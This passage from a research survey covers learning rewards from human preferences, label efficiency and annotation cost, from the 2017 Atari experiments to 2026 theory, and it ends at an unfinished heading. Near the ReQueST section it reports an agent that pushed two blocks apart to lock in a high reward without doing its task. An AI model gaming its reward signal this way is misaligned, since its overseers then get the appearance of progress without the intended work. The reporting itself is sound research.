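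Labels can also carry over from other tasks. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 human comparisons on each of up to three source tasks and none on the new task. It trained a shared representation of what made one clip better than another, used it to predict answers on the new task, and continued with PEBBLE. The agents matched or beat PEBBLE agents trained on the new task with labels from its true reward. When the source tasks used a different robot, results fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. But the agent gets no information about what the new task is, so it can succeed only if the new goal resembles the old ones. For example, it would have no way to determine whether a person wanted a drawer opened or closed.

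### Choosing where to spend the labels

In PEBBLE, the teacher usually compared the pairs of clips for which the reward model's predictions were least certain. But these pairs can come from behaviour the policy no longer produces, where more accurate rewards do little to improve the policy. QPA, which Hu, Li and colleagues published in 2024, therefore takes clips from the agent's most recent behaviour, so the labels improve the reward model in the situations that will determine the policy's next update.

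*UBP2*, the planner that seeks out uncertain behaviour while labels remain, approaches the same problem from the other side. *UBP2* changes what the agent does as well as which clips the teacher sees. The agent learns a model of the environment, imagines the results of many action sequences, and gives each sequence a score that combines

predicted reward + uncertainty about the reward + uncertainty about the environment + estimated later reward and its uncertainty

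with adjustable weights. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. The query rule also favours clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty, and it searches the agent's whole memory for them.

On ten Meta-World tasks, the agents averaged a success rate of 76.1%, against 60.8% to 62.6% for three other methods. The average fell to 69.3% without the special query rule and to 69.8% without uncertainty about the environment. Removing uncertainty about the reward lowered it only to 75.5%, which is surprising for a method meant to improve reward learning. These figures average the success rate over the whole of training, so faster learning raises them. All methods had the same label budget on each task, so the results mostly show that the agent needs less experience. On two tasks, the method remained effective with a smaller label budget.

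### From judgements of clips to rewards for steps

With few labels, a reward model can fit every answer and still give individual steps the wrong rewards. Bai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss function. If a person preferred one clip to another, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two clips' rewards grows, so training pushes the gap towards infinity. They softened the labels, replacing 1 and 0 with 1 − ε and ε. The loss is then lowest when the gap equals

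ln((1 − ε) / ε)

which is about 2.9 for ε = 0.05. The 10% allowance for random answers in 2017 limited the harm from a single wrong label, but it did not give the gap a best value in this way.

STAR also corrects the policy's estimates of future reward, which tend to be too high for actions the agent has never tried. It makes a second, cautious estimate from actions in the memory and keeps the policy close to it. On Cheetah, this reduced the overestimate to 7%, compared with 32% for SURF. Over the six tasks, STAR averaged 0.94 of SAC's score. With 100 labels, it succeeded 65% of the time on the Window Open task. The rate fell to 50% without the softened labels, 41% without the cautious estimate, and 10% without either.

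Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that the problem is more basic, because an answer constrains only the sum of a clip's rewards. If a five-step clip should total 10, the model can give each step 2, or give one step 10 and the rest 0, and both fit the answer equally well. The policy then trains on the rewards of single steps, which the labels don't constrain individually. Using the same network to score every clip rules out some of these assignments, but many still fit a few hundred answers.

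PAWS avoids single-step scores altogether. It fits a network to the comparisons in the usual way, adds up the network's output over a whole clip to get a total A, and trains the policy to imitate the recorded clips with weights

w = exp(A / λ)

All the actions in a clip share the same weight. A small λ concentrates the training on a few excellent clips, and a large one treats good and bad clips almost alike. To choose λ, the researchers set a target for the effective number of clips,

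n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 10 of 100 clips have equal weight and the rest have zero, n is 10. For the arm tasks, the target was 10% of the clips.

The table gives average success rates on ten Meta-World tasks. "Single-step weights" means the same network and data, but with a separate weight for each action. The last two rows give a range because the researchers tried two network designs.

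| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings without weights | 46% | 57% |
| Best rival method | 50% | 74% |
| Single-step weights | 40–44% | 63–67% |
| PAWS | 51–52% | 78% |

With 50 labels, weighting single steps worked worse than ignoring the labels. In another test, the researchers trained the network on 64-step clips and then weighted shorter stretches. Success fell from 78% with the full 64 steps to 70% with 16-step stretches and 64% with eight-step stretches.

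These experiments suited PAWS because the recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout and giving it a single weight lost little. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that PAWS would do less well on clips that mix good and bad actions. A learner that imitates recorded clips also cannot do much better than the best of them, whereas the 2017 agents could because they explored.

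### Scripted teachers and real people

Nearly all these numbers come from scripted teachers. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues attribute the use of scripted teachers to the cost and complexity of studies with people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with people other than their authors. A method that needs 100 perfect answers may need many more from a person, and each wrong answer matters more when the method uses fewer answers.

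The *B-Pref* benchmark, which the PEBBLE authors built with Anca Dragan, tries to close the gap with imperfect scripts. Its general teacher prefers the first clip with probability

exp(β · S₁) / (exp(β · S₁) + exp(β · S₂))

where S₁ and S₂ are the clips' true rewards, with the later steps of a clip counting for more if the teacher is short-sighted. A very large β gives a perfect teacher, and β = 0 gives one that guesses. Other versions of the teacher reverse a fixed share of their answers, declare a tie when the rewards are close, or skip a pair when neither clip is good enough.

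Reversing 10% of answers often did severe damage, and that rate is close to the error rate of the Atari contractors in 2018. But every *B-Pref* teacher bases its answers on the true reward, so none of them behaves like the Pong contractors, who consistently valued hitting the ball above scoring.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared labels from a script with labels from a crowd of people on the tasks of making a simulated robot stand, walk and run. They concluded that the script was a good substitute for people in some circumstances. The two kinds of label could produce similar policies even when the people and the script often disagreed. Policies trained on human labels were better early in training but worse at the end. Keeping only the pairs of clips on which people agreed with each other did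 not help much.

What people can see may explain the change over the course of training. Early on, a person can reward a promising movement before it earns any score, as the annotators did in Enduro in 2017. Late in training, both clips are good, and the script can detect differences too small for a person to notice. If so, tests with scripted labels will overstate how close human labels can bring an agent to its best performance.

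More recent tests with human labels have mostly been encouraging. The optimal transport method averaged 75.5 across seven tasks with human labels and 78.6 with scripted ones. Four people without a robotics background labelled the arm tasks, and the labels for the other tasks came from an earlier dataset. The table also includes results for agents trained on the same recordings with every reward set to zero.

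| Task | All rewards zero | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert data | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, medium-replay data | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert data | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Door Open | 59.6 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Drawer Open | 61.0 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Plate Slide | 38.4 | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep Into | 46.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

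The zero-reward column shows how much of each score comes from the recordings. On average, scripted labels added 24 points and human labels added 21, nearly nine tenths as much. On the arm tasks there was hardly any difference. On Walker with medium-expert data, however, the agent with human labels did worse than the agent with no reward. On a further task, Hopper with medium-replay data, scripted labels were by contrast ineffective for every method, even in large numbers, so the researchers had to use human labels in their main experiments.

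For PAWS, ten people who were not authors each made 50 comparisons on two arm tasks. The better version of PAWS succeeded 57% of the time at pressing a button and 86% at opening a door, compared with 45% and 74% for plain imitation, a gain of 12 points on each task. With scripted labels, the best gains over imitation were 13 points on the button and 22 on the door, so human labels helped about as much as scripted ones on the button and less on the door. This comparison is rough because imitation itself scored quite differently in the two experiments.

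Bai and colleagues also used human labels for their tests on recorded behaviour, with 500 comparisons on some tasks. STAR averaged 58.7 on maze tasks and 91.5 on walking and hopping, close to the best results of 58.8 and 90.3 with the true reward. All of these tests involve short physical movements that people can judge from a clip. The results support using scripts for such tasks, but they don't show that scripts can be trusted where people find the clips hard to judge.

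### Comparisons and ratings

The same number of labels can also take different amounts of work, because a person must watch two clips to make a comparison but only one to give a rating. Kharyal and colleagues point this out about their own experiments, in which a script rated clips on a scale for their method, R4, and compared clips for PEBBLE, SURF and QPA. Each method received the same number of answers, so the comparison methods used twice as many clips. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others on three of six simulated robot tasks and reached higher final scores on four.

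A rating can also carry more information than a comparison. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, or half a bit per clip, while a rating on a four-point scale gives up to two. In practice the advantage is smaller. When eight people rated clips for R4, they used between 4 and 12 grades, assigned almost no clips to some of them, and often gave different grades to clips with similar true rewards.

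R4 did nearly as well with participants' ratings as with scripted ones, and the participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they did not also compare clips, so the study cannot show whether rating or comparing is easier or more reliable. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips than when rating them. Watching two clips side by side may also take less than twice as long as watching one, so a fair comparison of the two methods would count minutes of human time, which few of these experiments report.

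## Three-dimensional worlds and the growth of label cost

Two DeepMind studies from 2022 applied reward learning to three-dimensional worlds seen from the agent's first-person view. Both used human feedback and report how much people gave. Unlike the Atari experiments, neither study asked people to choose between two clips, so the two are better evidence about how much human feedback is needed than about comparisons in particular.

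### Marking progress in the Playhouse

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) uses the Playhouse, a simulated house in which one player sets tasks and another carries them out. The first player might ask the second to put a tissue roll in the bath or to say whether the room contains a purple rocket. An agent learned the second player's part by imitating recordings of two people. Other people then set tasks for the agent in five-minute sessions.

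Comparing two of these sessions is difficult because their rooms, requests and conversations differ. Restarting both from the same point helps little, since long interactions soon diverge. The researchers therefore had annotators browse one recording at a time and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. If the request was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, annotators gave positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck, and negative marks for picking up something else or wandering into another room.

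A program turned these marks into comparisons between an earlier and a later moment of the same session. The reward model takes in everything the agent has seen and heard up to time t and outputs a utility U(t), an estimate of how well things have gone so far. For two moments s and t, with s the earlier, it assumes that the annotator prefers the later one with probability

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(s) − U(t)))

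This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with utilities at two moments in place of the summed rewards of two clips. Training raises this probability if only positive marks lie between s and t, and lowers it if only negative marks do. The program skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them, and penalises any change in utility where there are no marks. One mark therefore contributes to many comparisons, though these largely repeat the same information.

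The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). Over a session these changes add up to the final utility minus the initial one. An agent that approaches an object, backs away and approaches again therefore earns no extra reward, as long as the utility falls when it backs away. The Atari annotators had no practical way to balance rewards like this. The protection is incomplete, because the network takes the whole history as input and might reward the same progress twice. Abramson and colleagues also tried a reward model that predicted the marks directly. Agents trained on it did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than agents trained on the comparisons.

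Annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 sessions, about 14 per session or one every 21 seconds. The researchers added some negative examples without further annotation. For about a third of the sessions, they swapped in a request or a reply from another session, so that the agent's behaviour no longer matched what the person had asked for.

For reinforcement learning, the program recreated the starting conditions of a recorded session and replayed the person's requests while the agent acted freely. The recorded person could not respond to anything the agent did, so the agent could not learn to ask a clarifying question and use the answer. The agent also continued to imitate human players throughout this training.

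The trained agent then succeeded in 89% of interactions when people played with it and judged the results. The paper reports this as 92% of human performance in one place and 93% in another, which implies that people in the same role succeeded about 96% of the time. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate on a scripted test of placing one object next to another, but helped less with answering questions.

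Another comparison supports learning the reward from people. The researchers trained some agents on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on 162 difficult situations taken from real sessions, in which people made requests in their own words.

In the main experiment, annotators supplied all the marks before reinforcement learning began, so the agent trained against a frozen reward model. Freezing the reward model had ruined the agent's score in three Atari games, but in the Playhouse people judged that the agent had improved. Continued imitation probably helped by keeping the agent close to behaviour that the marks covered. Abramson and colleagues still describe human annotation for reinforcement learning, including their own, as "expensive, dynamic, and *local*", because a reward model is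 useful only for behaviour close to the current policy's.

The researchers tested repeated feedback on one skill, building towers. Annotators marked 55,000 sessions with the imitation agent, and the researchers used the marks to train a new agent. They then collected and marked another 66,000 sessions with that agent and trained again. Each round improved performance, and after the second the agent scored higher than people on a test of tower building.

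The tasks in all these sessions were short. Abramson and colleagues warn that annotators may mark whatever is easy to judge in the moment, and that the agent may then avoid steps that usually look like mistakes, even when a longer plan requires them. Training also gave more weight to near-term rewards, because a discount factor of 0.96 cut a reward 100 steps away to less than 2% of its value.

### Safe exploration and reward sketches

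In the other study, the researchers wanted an agent to learn about dangers without first running into them. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, used a method called ReQueST, which earlier work had tried only in simple two-dimensional tasks. The agent had to eat three apples in an arena, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the arena, the agent could fall off the edge. The method had four stages:

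1. Contractors explored the arena while trying to avoid danger. A network learned from their recordings to predict what the camera would see after any series of actions, which made it a learned simulator.
2. The simulator generated 500 videos from random actions, and a contractor gave feedback on them. A reward model trained on this feedback.
3. The program searched the simulator for action sequences that the reward model scored as high or as low as possible. A contractor gave feedback on 200 of these, and the researchers retrained the reward model.
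4. In the real arena, the agent repeatedly imagined 128 random action sequences, chose the one with the highest predicted reward and carried out its first 50 steps.

The third stage looks for errors in the reward model before the agent can exploit them, whereas online labels correct them only afterwards.

The feedback consisted of reward sketches, not comparisons. The contractor watched a clip of 50 steps and drew a curve with the mouse, giving the reward for each moment on a scale from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and fell below zero near the edge. The reward model learned to predict these numbers directly, without the Bradley-Terry model. The results therefore show what human feedback can achieve in such a world and how much of it is needed, but not that comparisons would have worked.

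| Human work | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | 15,000 trajectories, about 10 million frames | 160 person-hours |
| Sketches of random behaviour | 500 | 8 person-hours |
| Sketches of high-reward and low-reward behaviour | 200 | 2 person-hours |

The totals work out to just under a minute per sketch, though the paper also gives 90 seconds. Either is a long time for a clip that lasts less than a second, but each sketch provides dozens of reward values. Ten hours of sketching produced about 25,000 values, although neighbouring points on a smooth curve give little extra information.

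In the arena with the edge, ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Even in the best case, the ordinary agent fell more than 900 times before it learned to stay on. All the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring. But the ReQueST agent was less capable, eating two apples on average while the ordinary agent ate all three.

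A second version of the arena contained two blocks, and the distance between them set the ordinary agent's reward. This agent pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high value, and barely learned to eat apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its reward came from a model that the blocks could not affect.

Human feedback defined only part of the task. An agent that maximised the sketched reward would walk up to an apple and stay there, so Rahtz and colleagues wrote a program that added a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped, as it does when an apple disappears. They also tried replacing the sketches with simple labels of "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed the agent eating an apple, and an agent trained on these labels barely managed to eat one apple consistently.

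Performance levelled off after about 250 sketches, which suggests that the goal was easy to convey. The 160 hours of exploration went into learning how the arena worked, and a task with a more complicated goal might need a different split of human time.

### The early bills

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues calculated the cost of an Atari run. Labelling 5,000 pairs took about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting a computer for the day of training cost about $25, so free labels would have reduced the total only from about $61 to $25. Christiano and colleagues argued that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because labelling and computing costs were already comparable.

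In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues assumed a slower rate of 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At that rate, their full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours. The labels covered 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps. At 15 steps a second, 50 million steps amount to 926 hours of play, so each hour of labelling guided about 100 hours of play.

The cost of labelling is the number of labels times the time per label times the hourly wage. Labels for Atari games took little time because an annotator can understand 1.7 seconds of Pong almost at once. Relatively few were needed because something worth judging happens every few seconds in most of the games. A harder task can require more time per label, more labels, or both.

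### Longer recordings and rarer events

If people must watch two attempts in full to tell which is better, and each attempt lasts 30 minutes, a comparison takes an hour. At that rate, 6,800 comparisons take 6,800 hours, or 170 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. Playing the recordings side by side or at double speed would still leave thousands of hours of work. The number of labels is the same as in Atari, and each label is no more informative.

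The Playhouse study required human time on this scale. Its 364,690 sessions amount to about 30,000 hours of play, and every session had at least one person in it. Annotators spent further time marking the recordings, which they could skim faster than normal speed, but the paper does not report how much. Tower building alone accounts for about 10,000 hours of recordings.

Rare events increase the number of labels. Suppose the only event that matters happens on average once in 10,000 steps. A random clip of 25 steps then contains it with probability

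25 / 10,000 = 0.25%

and the chance that at least one clip in a pair contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)² ≈ 0.5%

Only about one pair in 200 therefore shows any difference, so about 34 of 6,800 random pairs would be informative. Collecting 6,800 informative pairs would take about 1.36 million comparisons, or about 1,800 hours at 750 comparisons an hour.

| Case | Comparisons | Time for each | Total time | Cost at the 2017 wage |
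|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 2017 | 5,000 | 3.6 seconds | 5 hours | $36 |
| Atari, 2018 | 6,800 | 4.8 seconds | 9 hours | $66 |
| Two 30-minute recordings per pair | 6,800 | 1 hour | 6,800 hours | $49,000 |
| Event once in 10,000 steps | 1.36 million | 4.8 seconds | 1,800 hours | $13,000 |

The other 199 pairs in 200 are ties, which still provide some information. Christiano and colleagues note that ties are quite informative for the reward model as long as they are not too common. Ties never made up a large majority of their data, but here they would make up 99.5% of the comparisons. An answer this predictable provides at most 0.05 bits on average, a twentieth of what an even choice between two clips provides.

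Longer clips would contain the event more often, but they also take longer to watch. With clips of 1,000 steps, about 17% of pairs would have the event in exactly one clip. At 15 steps a second, watching both clips takes 133 seconds, so each informative answer takes about 13 minutes of human time, compared with about 16 minutes for 25-step clips. The saving is small, and each answer must then be attributed to steps among 1,000 instead of 25 when the reward model is trained.

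The calculation assumes that the program draws clips at random and that people judge only the final event. Both 2022 studies avoided these conditions. The sketches rewarded the agent for approaching an apple as well as for eating it. The Playhouse annotators marked intermediate steps and found the important moments themselves, but they had to look through every recording to do so. A program can also choose the pairs, as several label-saving algorithms do, but it needs some information about what matters before it can find an event that it has rarely encountered.

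### What theory predicts about the number of labels

The two calculations hold the number of useful labels at 6,800. Theorists have asked how that number should grow with the length of the task and the complexity of the reward. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a learner that has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and one label for each, a noisy score for the whole trajectory. Every trajectory has H steps, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of trajectories that suffices to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best is

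n ≈ C · H⁴ / ε²

Here C measures how well the recordings cover good behaviour. If the best policy takes some action in some situation ten times as often as the recorded behaviour did, C is at least 10. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can do better than H⁴/ε² in the worst case, even when C is at most 2. With a reward label at every step, the lower limit is H³/ε². They attribute the extra factor of H to combining H rewards into a single label, because their worst-case example, a chain of situations with two possible actions at each, involves no exploration.

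The fourth power overstates the growth a little, because the total reward also grows with H. If the aim is to come within a fixed fraction p of the maximum total, then ε = p · H and the formula becomes

n ≈ C · H² / p²

Doubling the length of the task then quadruples the number of labels. If the annotator has to watch every step, each label also takes twice as long, so the total annotation time rises eightfold.

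For comparisons between whole trajectories, Ren and Xie prove that their algorithm needs a number that grows with H in the same way, multiplied by constants that depend on how people choose. Those constants can be large, because the Bradley-Terry curve is nearly flat where the trajectories differ greatly in total reward, and a change in the difference then hardly affects the answers. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, measure this flatness by κ, the inverse of the curve's slope at its flattest point. For a difference x, the inverse slope is

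exp(x) + exp(−x) + 2

which is 4 when the trajectories are equally good, about 150 when x is 5 and about 22,000 when x is 10. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a bound on regret in which learning from preferences adds a factor of √κ. For the same average shortfall, this multiplies the number of comparisons by κ.

Flatness has an even clearer effect when people judge single clips. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) consider an annotator who gives a thumbs up or thumbs down to each segment of a trajectory. When a segment's total reward is very high, nearly every answer is a thumbs up, and the learner can't tell a good action from a slightly better one. Du and colleagues prove that regret under this feedback must grow exponentially with segment length. If the annotator instead reports each segment's total reward,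 segment length hardly affects regret. Ren and Xie find a penalty for whole-trajectory scores, probably because they allow the noise in a score to be as large as the score itself. Du and colleagues add only a small independent error at each step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend the result to rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, and d is a simple measure of how rich a reward is. Rearranging their lower limit on regret, the number of thumbs-up or thumbs-down answers needed for a given average shortfall grows at least in proportion to

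d² · exp(L · r)

where L is the number of steps in a segment and r is the largest possible reward per step. Doubling the number of features quadruples the answers needed. If r is 1, making each segment two steps longer multiplies them by more than seven. The exponential factor need not carry over to comparisons, because two clips with similar totals stay on the steep part of the curve however long they are. It does suggest comparing clips of similar quality.

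In most real tasks, nobody can list the features in advance. Pavlovic and colleagues assume only that the reward and the environment are smooth functions of the situation and action. Their algorithm learns from one comparison per round, and they prove that its regret after K rounds grows no faster than about

K^(1 − a), with a = (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1)) and β = 1 + 2ν/D

where ν measures smoothness and D is how many numbers describe a situation and action. With ν = 2.5 and D = 1, halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about 10 times as many comparisons. With D = 5, it takes 4,096 times as many. Images contain thousands of numbers, so the guarantee is worthless for them unless something first reduces an image to a few that matter. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, and the real need may be far smaller.

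The worst case arises when an attempt succeeds only if every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with one success-or-failure label per recorded trajectory may need at least 2^(H−2) trajectories to find even a moderately good policy, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps this is about 260,000, and for 30 steps about 270 million. Almost every attempt fails, which reveals very little about which steps were right. Comparisons would hardly help, because two failed attempts tie. Marks for intermediate progress, like those in the Playhouse, would solve this problem if people could place them correctly.

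These results describe how fast the number of labels needed can grow in unfavourable cases, and they are poor forecasts for a particular task. For a task of 1,000 steps and a shortfall of 10%, H²/p² is 100 million labels, while 6,800 labels on short clips were enough for respectable play in most Atari games. Real environments have structure that the hardest mathematical examples lack. Nobody has measured how the number of human comparisons grows as a realistic task gets longer, so it is unclear which of these growth rates apply in practice.

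### Why the cost per task may fall

A reward model that starts with useful knowledge has less to learn from labels. In the bound by Liu and colleagues, reducing 1,000 features to the 100 that matter would cut the number of labels needed a hundredfold. Pretraining a network on large amounts of other data is one way to find such features. It barely helped in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues used layers from a small image-recognition network. Better pretrained networks have since allowed robots to learn from 100 comparisons of full attempts, or from as few as five or ten labels on simple arm tasks.

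Abramson and colleagues also started their reward model from pretrained weights, taken from the imitation agent, which already connected words with objects. They expected models trained on internet data to significantly reduce the amount of human data needed. But pretraining does not shorten a 30-minute recording. It also provides no information about what a particular person wants, so some labels remain necessary even when the network interprets every recording correctly.

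Several tasks can also share one reward model. Each Atari game needed its own labels, but the Playhouse reward model takes the request as part of its input, so a single network can score fetching a cup, counting chairs or answering a question about colour. During training, the agent's predicted reward rose about as much on recorded sessions it had not trained on as on those it had. This suggests that the agent had not merely memorised particular requests, although the predicted reward came from the same reward model in both cases.

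Sharing a reward model across tasks saves human time only if there are enough tasks. If we take the Playhouse total as 30,000 hours, the model would have to serve more than 3,000 tasks before the time per task fell below the nine hours needed for an Atari game. An agent that takes requests in ordinary language might face that many. If the recorded sessions contained about 3.5 requests each, as the evaluation sessions did, people made well over a million requests, though many must have been variations on the same few skills.

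ReQueST's learned simulator contains no information about which outcomes are good, so the 160 hours of exploration used to train it could be reused for any task in the same arena. A new goal might need only about ten hours of sketches. This saving is still hypothetical, because Rahtz and colleagues trained agents only to collect apples. It would disappear if the new task depended on parts of the world that the contractors had not explored.

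One reason to replace people with vision-language models is to make each judgement cheaper. While people do the judging, shared reward models and pretraining reduce labelling most for skills that resemble what the model has already learned. Improving performance beyond what the model has learned can still take a lot of labelling. The two rounds of tower building used 121,000 sessions to improve one skill, even though the agent and reward model both started from a network that had learned from people playing in the same house.

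## Judging a long task from a short clip

Short clips keep labels cheap, but an annotator who watches 1.7 seconds of a game can't see how the agent got there or what happens next. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to ignore both.

### What the 2017 annotators had to judge

Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. They then had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", counting only events they saw in it. An agent deserved no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level. A clip that began just after the agent had died counted as average play, while a clip that showed the death was definitely bad.

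The robotics instructions also specified how to weigh the better and worse moments within a clip. In Reacher, an arm that stayed at a medium distance from the target throughout was to be rated above one that was near for part of the clip and far for the rest. Suppose one arm stays at distance 1 and another spends half the clip at 0 and half at 2. Both average a distance of 1, so the rule implies a penalty that grows faster than the distance. Squared distance is one such penalty, averaging 1 for the first arm and 2 for the second.

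These rules suit the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the rewards inside the two clips. If contractors had preferred clips because they came from a later level, the reward model would have learned to reward every step on that level, whatever the agent did there. The rules also gave contractors a simple standard for comparing clips that began in different situations.

In principle, annotators can ignore what happens after a clip without harming the result. In chess, for example, an annotator who does this marks down a clip of a queen sacrifice and later prefers a clip that shows the checkmate. The reinforcement learning algorithm then has to learn that the sacrifice leads to the checkmate, just as it would if it trained on the true reward.

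Short clips can teach an agent the value of an action only if the action's result appears in some labelled clips and follows soon enough. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in Atari, so a reward that arrives a minute later counts for about 0.0001 of its value. Some harm appears in no clip, for example when a robot leaves a gas tap open and the episode ends before anything happens.

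Annotators also have to follow their instructions. OpenAI reported that agents trained on human feedback learned to value oxygen in Seaquest and to anticipate rewards in Breakout and Pong. The contractors' guide to Seaquest mentioned running out of air, which may explain why the agents learned to value oxygen. But the contractors may also have looked ahead despite instructions not to.

### A lower reward from a better decision

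*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example of why people might consider what would happen after a clip ends. Two clips show a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before a crash. In the other, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. Under the 2017 rules, the first clip is better because nothing bad happens in it, but most people would probably prefer the second.

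The two verdicts correspond to different ways of scoring a clip. Partial return is the sum of the true rewards inside it:

partial return = Σ r(s_t, a_t)

Regret measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones:

regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)]

Here V\*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would collect from situation s onwards. Q\*(s, a) is the total if the agent first takes action a and then follows the best policy. A perfect decision adds nothing to the regret. If chance plays no part, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

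regret = V\*(start) − [partial return + V\*(end)]

The table applies this to the two cars, with an illustrative cost of 1 for a scrape and 10 for a crash.

| | Car heading for the wall | Car escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −1 |
| Best total still possible at the start, V\*(start) | 0 | −1 |
| Best total still possible at the end, V\*(end) | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula works with either score. With partial return, it predicts that an annotator will choose the car heading for the wall with probability 0.73. With regret, where lower is better, it predicts that the annotator will choose the escaping car with probability above 0.9999.

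### What people weigh when they compare clips

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who devised this example, tested which score better predicts people's choices. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road surface. A coin reduced that cost by 1 dollar and a roadblock increased it by 1.

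After practising, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.57 with regret, 0.62 with partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.57, 0.54 and 0.50 for the answers people actually gave, so neither score predicted individual choices well. Still, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it started.

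The researchers then learned rewards from the human answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, the learner that assumed regret found a near-optimal policy more often than the one that assumed partial return. With about 180 or more, both always found one. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return learner's results, and without that batch its policies did worse than random driving.

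The participants knew all the rewards and nobody told them to ignore the future, so the 2017 contractors may have come closer to judging by partial return. Judging by regret also requires some idea of what good play looks like. The researchers designed the delivery task so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find. People therefore didn't need perfect judgement for regret to predict their choices better than partial return did. They would probably follow regret less closely in a game they barely understood.

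### When the learner assumes the wrong score

Suppose an annotator prefers a clip of a car escaping from a wall to a clip of a car speeding towards one. If the learner assumes that people compare partial returns, the total reward within each clip, it must assign more reward to the escape than to the approach to fit this preference. It may usefully learn that speeding towards a wall is bad, but the preference is equally consistent with a reward for scraping walls.

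With ideal data, the wrong assumption can be harmless. If chance plays no part and annotators judge perfectly by regret, the reward model can fit their answers by giving each step from s to s′ the reward

r + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

Over a whole episode, the V\* terms cancel except for the value of the starting situation, which the agent cannot change, so the same policy remains the best. Real annotators estimate these values roughly, and their bonuses for progress may therefore not cancel, as the "reward pits" of 2018 showed.

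Comparisons of partial return also don't determine the reward's constant offset. Knox and colleagues found that, without a special correction, the partial-return learner performed catastrophically in grid worlds where episodes can end early. Comparisons of regret avoid this problem, because a constant that changes the best policy also changes which clips show good decisions.

A learner can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that people judge by regret when they judge only immediate outcomes. They then choose the car heading for the wall, and the learner wrongly infers that they approve of the decision to drive at it.

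Partial return and regret also differ when outcomes depend on chance. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the partial return is high, but so is the regret, because buying the ticket was still a poor decision. Error-free comparisons by regret, unlike those by partial return, can show whether a gamble is worth taking, because the annotator would rank even a losing gamble above the safe choice if gambling was the better decision.

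However, regret is harder to compute. V\* depends on the reward, so in principle the learner has to solve the whole task again each time the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues avoided this by estimating V\* from a set of ready-made policies. This worked for a small grid with a reward that was a weighted sum of known features, and they left deep learning to future work.

### Training people to fit the formula

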